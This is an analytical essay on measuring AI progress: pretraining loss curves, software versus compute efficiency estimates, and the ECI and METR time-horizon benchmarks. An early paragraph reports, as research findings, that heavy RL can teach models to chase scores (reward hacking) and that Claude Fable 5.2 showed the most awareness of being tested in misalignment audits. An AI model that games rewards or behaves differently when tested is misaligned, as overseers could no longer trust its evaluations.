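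o1, which came between them, had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of the three and scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models had almost identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Some of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from compute that a pretraining curve leaves out, so software doesn't account for all of it. RL uses compute in training, and o3 also uses far more compute than GPT-4o on each question. OpenAI's flat loss from 2023 to 2025 therefore can't show that compute stopped mattering in those years, nor can the fall in 2026 show that pretraining has become the main route to progress again.

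This is the first of three drawbacks Kaplan lists. The second is that a company can easily make its loss look worse. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding extra training goals, and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on loss while building a stronger model. Companies have little reason to do this now, but if regulators or rivals ever tie limits to loss, later points on these curves will be less trustworthy than the ones so far.

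The third drawback concerns safety. Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that went through later training together, scoring them for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The score fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

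### Why the capability indices kept to their trend

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. If lower loss makes models more capable, the faster fall should have appeared in OpenAI's benchmark results. The lack of a break is even stranger if, as Pachocki expects, small reductions in loss bring larger gains in intelligence as loss nears its floor.

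The capability indices began rising faster earlier, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's individual models show the same contrast. Between GPT-4o and o3, the ECI score rose by 22 points in eleven months with no change in loss. Between o3 and Astra, which scored 176.4, it rose more slowly, by 27 points in nineteen months, even though loss fell by 0.141.

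Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that Techkoll summarises. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length, check their work and correct mistakes. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so they measure the two abilities together. On this view, OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens up to 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, while the two abilities combined kept improving at a similar pace.

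METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and the three researchers present the idea only as a possibility. The idea fits GPT-4o and o3 very well, but it requires that gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. One reason to expect this timing is that by 2025 RL had grown so large that companies could no longer multiply it cheaply, though the timing could also be a coincidence.

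nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a different reading of the indices. When one separates the companies, OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and large-scale RL for reasoning may simply have reached Anthropic later. If so, RL has driven the breaks in the indices at both companies, and there is less reason to expect a change in pretraining loss to show up as another one.

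Scoring the same models with a small, fixed number of output tokens would test METR's idea directly. If the three researchers are right, these scores should have risen slowly at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 and quickly in 2026, as loss fell. There is already a hint of this in an OpenAI finding, which Kaplan acknowledges, that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls.

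## Separating better software from more compute

The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published plot loss against calendar date, so they combine the effects of better methods and bigger training runs. To separate the two, researchers either compare models that companies have already released, or train their own models with old and new methods and measure the difference. Comparisons of released models can include frontier models, but outsiders have to guess how the companies built them. Researchers get clearer results by training their own models, though so far they have done this only with very small ones.

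### Reading the rate off released models

The simplest estimate uses a list of models with their training compute, benchmark scores and release dates. The analyst picks a score and checks how much less compute later models took to reach it. If one model reached a score of 60 with 10²⁴ operations and another did so two years later with 10²³, the required compute fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year.

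Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on the MMLU benchmark. To convert the higher score into compute, one can use the trend in MMLU scores among GPT models that don't reason to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match it. The estimate implies software progress of 2× to 5× a year, or between 32× and 3,100× over five years. Better training may not explain all of this gain, because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and GPT-3 did not.

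Few models get the same score, so one unusual pair can distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to a gain of about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had better methods than xAI.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of models, because an analyst could honestly report very different rates of progress from the same study. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast the compute needed for image recognition had fallen. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is 2.9× a year. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000× a year.

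### Fitting one equation to all the models

Analysts can avoid choosing a score by fitting an equation to the whole list. In its simplest form, the equation is

score = a + k × log₁₀(C) + s × t

C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The fit estimates k, the points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and s, the points gained each year at the same compute. Software progress is measured as the yearly growth in compute that would have added the same s points, which is a factor of 10^(s/k). If k is 10 and s is 5, software improves 3.2× a year.

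The result is very sensitive to k. If the fit gives a k of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute when the true value is 10, the same yearly improvement looks like software progress of 10× a year.

The table gives some of the estimates in Ho's review. The 3× estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, and the 16× estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of catch-up.

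| Study | Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | joint equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | joint equation | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI | fixed scores | 16× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |

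The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, MIRI's is an 80% interval, and the direct comparison lists its lowest and highest results. The error bars in the review's chart run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. That guess covers all of training, while nearly all of the estimates mainly reflect pretraining. Companies publish too little about the compute they use in later training for anyone to estimate a trend. Ho also thinks companies tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look somewhat faster than it is.

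As Ho argues, the different methods all give results consistent with fast progress, which is some evidence for it. But the methods use similar lists of released models, so they can share errors.

### When some companies have better software

One such error is to assume, as Ho's 2024 study did, that every company's software is equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can badly distort the result, because companies choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

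Suppose a company with excellent methods can lead the market after a modest training run, while a rival with worse methods needs a huge run to keep up. The two models get similar scores from very different amounts of compute. The equation doesn't account for the difference in methods, so compute appears to make little difference. As a result, the estimate of k is too low and the estimate of software progress is too high. Grok 4 and GPT-5 fit this pattern.

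Whitfill found a sign that this had happened. The 2024 study used loss instead of benchmark scores, so the exponent on training data, β, takes the place of k. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep methods fixed, but the 2024 study got about 0.04 from released models. The rate of software progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the estimated rate nine times too large.

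This ninefold error applies to the logarithm of the growth rate. If it affected the entire 3× estimate, the corrected figure would be the ninth root of 3, or 1.13× a year. Software would then have contributed very little compared with compute. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

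The error can also go the other way. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the equation overstates the contribution of compute and data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better methods were paired with smaller datasets, and as 16.5% when they were paired with larger ones. The size of the error depended on how much Whitfill assumed methods differ between companies. Adding more models of the same kind to the data wouldn't correct the error.

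### Retraining old and new methods

Researchers can remove this bias by training the models themselves, because they then choose how much compute each model gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. They then compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which all of them could reach.

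Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that rescales signals inside the network reduced it by a factor of 1.87, while simplifying that step gave a factor of only 1.09. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Papers introducing such methods had usually reported larger gains than later comparisons found.

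The gains also overlap. When the team replaced four modern parts with older ones at the same time, the measured loss of efficiency was only 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× expected from replacing each part separately. This is probably because researchers designed each part to work with the others of its time, so an old part does worse in a modern model than it did originally. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore overstate software progress.

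The efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, by contrast, grew with compute. Epoch AI reports that in the study's first version, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The figures of 7.9 and 29 given earlier come from a later revision.

At the smaller scale, the measured gains are much smaller than the statistical estimates. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their measured gain of 7.9× by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×), and got 76×. Ho's 2024 study estimated a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team instead extrapolated all the gains to 10²³ operations, the total in the first version was more than 20,000×.

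### Why two changes account for most of the gain

The extrapolation uses a curve for each kind of network, L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, and 1.9 is the assumed floor on the loss. The exponent α sets how fast the loss above that floor shrinks as compute grows.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

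The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer parts save roughly the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the modern Transformer's gives the compute advantage of a Transformer trained with C operations:

advantage ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4, so a small difference between two exponents becomes a factor of thousands at large scale. By contrast, a method that saves 1.4× on a small model still saves about 1.4× on a large one.

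The other scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's, which saves more compute as training budgets grow. Gundlach's team calculated this gain from Chinchilla's formula instead of training models, and got 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. However, they used the formula's original constants, and the corrected ones give a gain of only about 2.4×.

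This doesn't change the total, because the team derived its curve for Kaplan-style training by adjusting the measured Transformer curve with the same formula. It does raise the Transformer's share of the logarithmic gain from 72% to about 78% and lower the Chinchilla correction's share from 16% to about 11%.

There are probably more than two scale-dependent changes. The study treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one paper that found 7× at 10²² operations and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. It has little benefit for small models but much more for large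 ones.

### How far the curves can stretch

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so an estimate at 10²³ extends the curve by a factor of more than a million in compute. The final experiments took three days in total on eight older Nvidia chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence for scale dependence as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments this small.

The revision gives a more cautious total of 3,360× for 2023, down from 6,930× in the first version. To test how much the revised total depends on the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the losses at small scale change too, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The wider range is less useful because it includes curves that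 don't match the team's own measurements.

Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the range of totals from 485× to 35,860× corresponds to 1.8× to 2.6× a year, with a central estimate of 2.1×. The yearly rate is therefore much less uncertain than the total, provided the curves stay straight.

The larger uncertainty is whether Transformers do gain more from scale than LSTMs, and changing the exponent can't test that. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone has tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team did find that a two-layer LSTM scaled worse than its single-layer one. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference in how the designs gained from more data.

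A stronger test would be fairly cheap. The formula predicts that an LSTM needs about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations to match a modern Transformer trained with 10¹⁸. At 30% utilisation, that would take three and a half days on one H100, though an LSTM would probably run less efficiently because it processes text one token at a time. Matching a Transformer trained with 10²⁰ operations would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 at $2 an hour. If the LSTM needed much less compute than predicted, the large totals would shrink.

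The study's "frontier" is also well below the real one, because it follows a trend line through notable models. That line reaches about 2 × 10²³ operations in 2025, less than GPT-3 used in 2020. At the compute of Grok 4, the formula gives the Transformer an advantage of about 200,000× over the LSTM, but nobody can check that by training an LSTM with that much compute.

### When methods and compute change together

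If the size of a software gain depends on compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between software and compute. Suppose developers start with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations and end with a modern Transformer trained with 10²². The table uses the formula above to show effective compute as a multiple of the starting point.

| Training compute | LSTM | Modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|
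| 10¹⁷ | 1 | 37 |
| 10²² | 100,000 | 325 million |

Changing only the method gives 37×, and changing only the compute gives 100,000×. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would give 3.7 million×. It actually gives 325 million×. The extra factor of about 87 appears only with both changes, because the Transformer's advantage grows from 37× to about 3,250× as compute increases.

Measured in logarithms, compute alone accounts for 59% of the total gain, software alone for 18%, and the interaction between them for 23%. An analyst who compares the two methods at the final scale counts the interaction toward software and reports 59% for compute. One who compares them at the starting scale counts it toward compute and reports 82%. Both calculations are correct, so readers need to know the scale at which a study compared the methods to interpret the share it reports for compute.

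Measured software progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers have already switched to the Transformer and change nothing else, while training compute grows 5× a year. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM then grows by a factor of 5^0.388, or about 1.87, each year, but there is no software progress relative to last year's Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the study assumes a constant 2× gain over ordinary Transformers.

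Forethought uses the study's first version to estimate software progress without growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the estimated software gain was 21,400× (about 3.5× a year) along the rising compute trend, but only 155× (about 1.9× a year) at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the 155× came from the switch to the Transformer, so later software progress at that compute level was even slower.

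Compute growing 5× a year accounts for about 71% of progress at the 1.9× rate and 56% at the 3.5× rate. So even at the higher rate, compute contributes more than software to progress in pretraining.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach's team compared all its models on the same dataset, so its experiments could not detect gains from better data, which may be large. Ho's best guess of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in model design alone could explain so much, and thinks better data accounts for much of the gain. Beren Millidge makes the same case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to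 do well.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better model recipes and better data. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

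Patel and Han found that data and recipes had mostly independent effects on the test score, but their gains overlapped when measured in compute. The separate gains of 12× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, while the two changes together improved efficiency by only about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. As with the parts of the Transformer, multiplying the separate gains would exaggerate the total.

Data may not matter as much at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps it a lot. A large model needs far more text, and a strict filter may leave it with too little. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is better not to filter at all. The small experiments may therefore overstate the role of data and understate that of model design, including design changes that make very large training runs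 possible.

On the other hand, Ho points out that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only as compute grows can't explain that, but better data and better post-training methods can. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, which suggests they think it matters. These 2025 gains are the best evidence against giving scale-dependent methods most of the credit for recent progress. The comparison of LSTMs with Transformers may explain progress well up to 2023 but poorly since then.

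Distillation also inflates some estimates, because analysts usually leave out the larger model's compute. But it can't fully explain the high estimates, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

The cost of matching GPT-2 offers a rough check on the retraining results from outside the laboratory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The post tentatively splits this 600-fold fall into four parts: 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Together, the better algorithms and data give 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. This is in line with the retraining results, though the split is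 a guess that the post's author didn't check closely.

At small scale, pretraining software seems to have improved by about 1.6× to 1.9× a year. Ho's 10× could still be right for frontier models, since it also covers later training. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10× on some benchmarks, equivalent to several years of pretraining progress at those rates. But nobody outside the companies has trained frontier-scale models with both old and new methods, so the evidence for 10× is still mostly statistical estimates.

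### How companies probably measure efficiency

Companies can measure software progress better than outsiders can, because they have their own scaling curves and know what changed between models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence therefore distorts companies' figures much less than it distorts long historical comparisons. Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress while compute stays fixed, but the argument applies to any estimate of software progress.

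Davidson illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods in 2026. It then extends its 2025 scaling curve and finds that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about 3.3× from better methods.

That figure still includes some benefit from the larger training run. To remove it, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods using only 10²⁵ operations, then work out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. On a log scale, about a quarter of the original gain would then have depended on the extra compute.

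The distortion is small because the comparison goes back only one year. The 2025 curve already includes the Transformer and every other method the company was using by then, so any further advantage those methods gain from scale is credited to compute. In the earlier example, where developers had stopped inventing anything, this calculation would correctly show no software progress. Only methods introduced during the year can inflate the result, and only by as much as one year's growth in compute allows. Even if those methods improved on the 2025 ones as steeply as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the 3.3× estimate would fall only to about 2.2×.

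I find it convincing that companies should measure efficiency this way, but Davidson is guessing that they do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, and that figure includes better ways of running models on the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how including these could count the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%. They might record a software gain of 1.5×, but an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips at 60% utilisation has already counted that gain as compute.

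Davidson's correction also doesn't cover the compute that companies use to find new methods. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so researchers have to test them in large, expensive runs. A 2.5× gain at fixed training compute may still have required a growing amount of compute for experiments.

Davidson wants companies to publish the results of this calculation. They would need to give last year's scaling curve and the performance of this year's methods at last year's compute. Meta's comparison with Llama 4 Maverick comes close, since it covers old and new methods at the same level of capability. But it gives only one data point, so readers can't tell how much of the gain would remain at a smaller scale.

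## Trends in benchmark scores and task length

Outsiders can't train frontier-scale models to compare old and new methods, but they can test the models that companies release on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Epoch AI has combined scores from many benchmarks for well over a hundred models since 2023, far more than the few with published training losses. These scores are fairly good evidence of how fast AI has improved, but much weaker evidence of why.

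### From single tests to an index

A benchmark stops being useful once models do well on it. METR researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that models do poorly on a new benchmark at first, then developers improve the models until scores are near 100%, or a little lower if the test contains errors. The tasks in one benchmark also tend to be about equally hard, so it can't track progress over many years.

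The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins benchmarks of different difficulty using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Its formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The table shows two invented tests with a = 0.2.

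| Model's ability | Score on easy test (difficulty 130) | Score on hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by ten points in each row, but the score on the easy test rises by 38 points, then 10, then less than 2. By the last row, only the hard test can distinguish between strong models. The two tests share a scale because some models have taken both. If a model scores 88% on one test and 12% on the other, the formula puts the tests' difficulties 20 points apart. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, and sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ability score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

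Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The rise has been uneven. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 1 September. Extending the trend line to early November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, has a reported score of 174, at the top of that range, but one score is not enough to show that the trend has steepened.

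### Measuring ability in human time

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Rein's shortest example, picking out which of several files probably holds a password, takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled embeddings takes an engineer about eight hours.

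METR usually has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. It then runs each model on the tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula that METR originally fitted to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 4 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 37 minutes.

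The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. A model with a four-hour horizon tends to succeed consistently at some four-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each one. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

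In September 2025 Rein said horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous five or six years, which is growth of 3.3× a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026, or 10× a year. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and public models later reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That increase is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

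### Testing for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, predicted later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They tested each curve on data not used to fit it so that it would not score better merely for having extra bends.

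They applied the test to ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for acceleration is clearer than the evidence for a sudden break.

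Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on these conditions. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

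The estimated date of a break in the trend depends on the shape of the fit. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the change in ECI in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A jump in scores hidden by the fit could explain the early date. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, and it rises about 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024, if the reasoning line is extended backwards. A fit that requires the lines to connect may therefore date the break too early, because it can only show a sudden jump as a gradual rise.

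### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

The industry's frontier is the best score from any company, so one company can cause a break in its trend. In nostalgebraist's interpretation, the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models overtook the others and dominated the frontier for a while, and Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check using the first and last models in each period.

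| Company | Models compared | Dates | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2024 to April 2026 | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 |

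These figures support the basic pattern, although OpenAI's speed-up is 2.7× and Anthropic's is 1.7×. The frontier is now rising a little more than twice as fast as before 2024. If two separate causes had each doubled the pace of the whole industry, it would be rising four times as fast. This is why nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later.

The scores also raise a problem for that explanation, because Anthropic was using RL for reasoning well before its progress sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than the best Claude model of four months earlier. But over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only 5.1 points, a rate of 8.6 points a year. If RL caused the later acceleration, Anthropic must have greatly expanded or improved it during 2025, but outsiders have no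 compute figures to check this.

Another possible cause is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of ECI had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for the 1.9-fold estimate as about 1.3× to 3×. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted material "had multiple plausible interpretations".

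A larger model could also have caused part of the rise. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also matched quite well with a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The trend in Epoch AI's public scores is similarly sensitive to single releases. If the last period in the table ended with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, Anthropic's rate would be 16.4 points a year instead of 22.4, and the acceleration would be only about 1.3×.

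Later releases should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted RL late, its faster pace should hold steady for a while, then ease once RL is so large a part of training that multiplying it would greatly raise the total cost. If AI research tools are the cause, Anthropic's pace should keep increasing, and OpenAI should speed up again.

### What the timing reveals about the cause

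The compute records don't show training compute growing suddenly faster in 2024, which could have explained the break in the industry's trend. The timing fits a new training method better than a surge in total compute. But that method also let developers use more compute effectively, both in RL and in longer reasoning. As Epoch AI points out, heavier RL, greater inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the timing alone can't separate their effects.

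Companies also improved their models in different ways over this period. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's base model, while Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling up pretraining, according to SemiAnalysis. A single trend line through the best models doesn't show these differences.

The lack of a break on WeirdML is a better clue to the cause than the date is. A general improvement in pretraining should have helped on all four measures, whereas RL on mathematics and coding should have helped most in the areas where developers had used it. The result therefore favours RL, but only weakly, because there was little early data.

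A steady trend is even weaker evidence about its cause. Suppose that in one year training compute grows 5×, or 0.70 tenfold increases, and ECI rises 14 points. The table shows three ways to divide that gain among possible causes.

| ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

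More compute, better methods, or a mix of the two could produce the same trend line in benchmark scores or task length. More years of data wouldn't help distinguish these explanations if compute kept growing and methods kept improving at the same steady rates as before. To separate them, an analyst needs models whose compute was well above or below the trend for their date, or experiments that change one input at a time.

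Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 gives a rough upper limit on how much pretraining compute raises scores. GPT-4.5 used about nine times as much compute and scored 11.4 points higher. Some of that gain presumably came from two years of better methods, but if all of it came from compute, a tenfold increase adds 12 points. At that rate, training compute growing 5× a year would add 8.4 points a year. That could account for all the progress of non-reasoning models but only 60% of the current 14 points a year. The limit is rough because GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points, and it doesn't cover compute spent on RL or on longer reasoning.

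### Scales without natural units

ECI's frontier rises linearly and METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but the two trends are consistent. In both formulas, a constant gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a constant factor. METR then converts ability into the time tasks take humans, so equal gains in ability appear as repeated doublings of the time horizon.

The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The increase in hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, and Opus 4.5.

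Neither scale is clearly the right one. ECI's equal steps depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch parts of the scale while leaving the order of the models almost unchanged. The choice of scale therefore affects claims that progress has doubled in speed much more than claims about which model is better.

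Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, around the time of the break. But the unevenness probably didn't create the break, because METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability almost exactly, before those estimates are converted to time.

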